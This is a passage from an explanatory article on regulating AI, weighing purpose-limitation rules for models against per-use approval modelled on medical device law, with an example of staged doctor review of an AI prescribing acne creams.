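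Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their rule would help research, because patients are more willing to share their data if they trust that it will not reach an insurer. That is plausible for medical records, but less so for photographs of fruit. The duties they propose vary with the risk, so a system that grades melons would not need to be registered. But the basic rule would still apply, and someone would still have to establish why the original pictures had been collected.

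They also say that developers could continue to release models openly. The law would require everyone who downloaded a model to keep to its stated purpose. If a model had possible high-risk uses, a public authority would decide beforehand whether the developer could release it or had to host it instead. Unlike a licence, the law would bind people who had never agreed to any terms. Violations would be no easier to detect, since an employer could still run a downloaded copy on a private computer. Fines would mainly deter companies that operate openly and have something to lose.

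The proposal fits general-purpose models worst. Their training text comes from billions of web pages that people wrote for many different reasons, and few of them expected it to help train a chatbot. Nobody could train such a model lawfully if each page's original purpose were binding, but the rule would exclude almost nothing if a developer could state a purpose as broad as "assisting users". Ruschemeier told heise online that large companies should have to prove where their training data comes from, but she was not very hopeful because they had already copied almost the entire web.

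The proposal is therefore strongest for models that make predictions about people and are trained on data supplied in confidence. Their purpose is usually clear, often because the people who supplied the data signed a form describing the purpose.

### Approving one use at a time

Laws can also require permission for each use and leave the model itself unrestricted. Medical device law has worked this way for decades. In Europe, a manufacturer states what a device is for and provides evidence that it is safe and effective for that purpose. Anyone who changes the purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties. The AI Act defines intended purpose in very similar terms, and its Article 25 applies much the same rule about changes of purpose to AI.

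Approval for one use does not show that a system works for another. If a regulator approved the depression detector for use by psychiatrists, a company wanting to sell it to general practitioners would have to show that it also works for their patients, fewer of whom have depression. This difference matters because the share of false alarms can depend on how common a condition is, as it did when different hospitals used the sepsis alarm.

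Rules about approved uses control sellers better than users. In the United States, a manufacturer can't market a medical device for a purpose the regulator hasn't cleared, but a doctor may generally use it for that purpose. This lets doctors use their professional judgement and discover new uses. It also relies on doctors being trained, licensed and liable for mistakes, which is not true of most people who might put a language model to a new use.

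A regulator can also limit what a system may do within an approved use. Suppose a state lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Doctors check its work less closely as the number of patients grows.

| Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
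| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The short list limits the damage even if the AI has learned the wrong rule. The AI might choose an unsuitable cream, but it can't prescribe an opioid. Nobody has to predict every mistake, because the list rules out whole classes of them. A developer could also restrict a general language model this way, using a separate program to reject any output not on the list.

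The reviews are better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. If the AI makes a harmful choice for one patient in 1,000, there is about a 10% chance that this happens at least once among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance among the first 500. The weekly samples will miss some of the later cases. This may be acceptable for acne creams, but the same schedule would be too short for a drug with rare and fatal side effects. Utah has started with a safer task, letting an AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, where a doctor has already chosen the drug.

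Requiring approval for each use would be slow and expensive if it covered everything people do with a general-purpose model. It is more practical where an activity already needs permission, such as prescribing drugs or running driverless cars on public roads. Anyone can ask a chatbot about acne, but a pharmacist needs a valid prescription before handing over a prescription cream. A state can therefore control AI prescribing without controlling the model.
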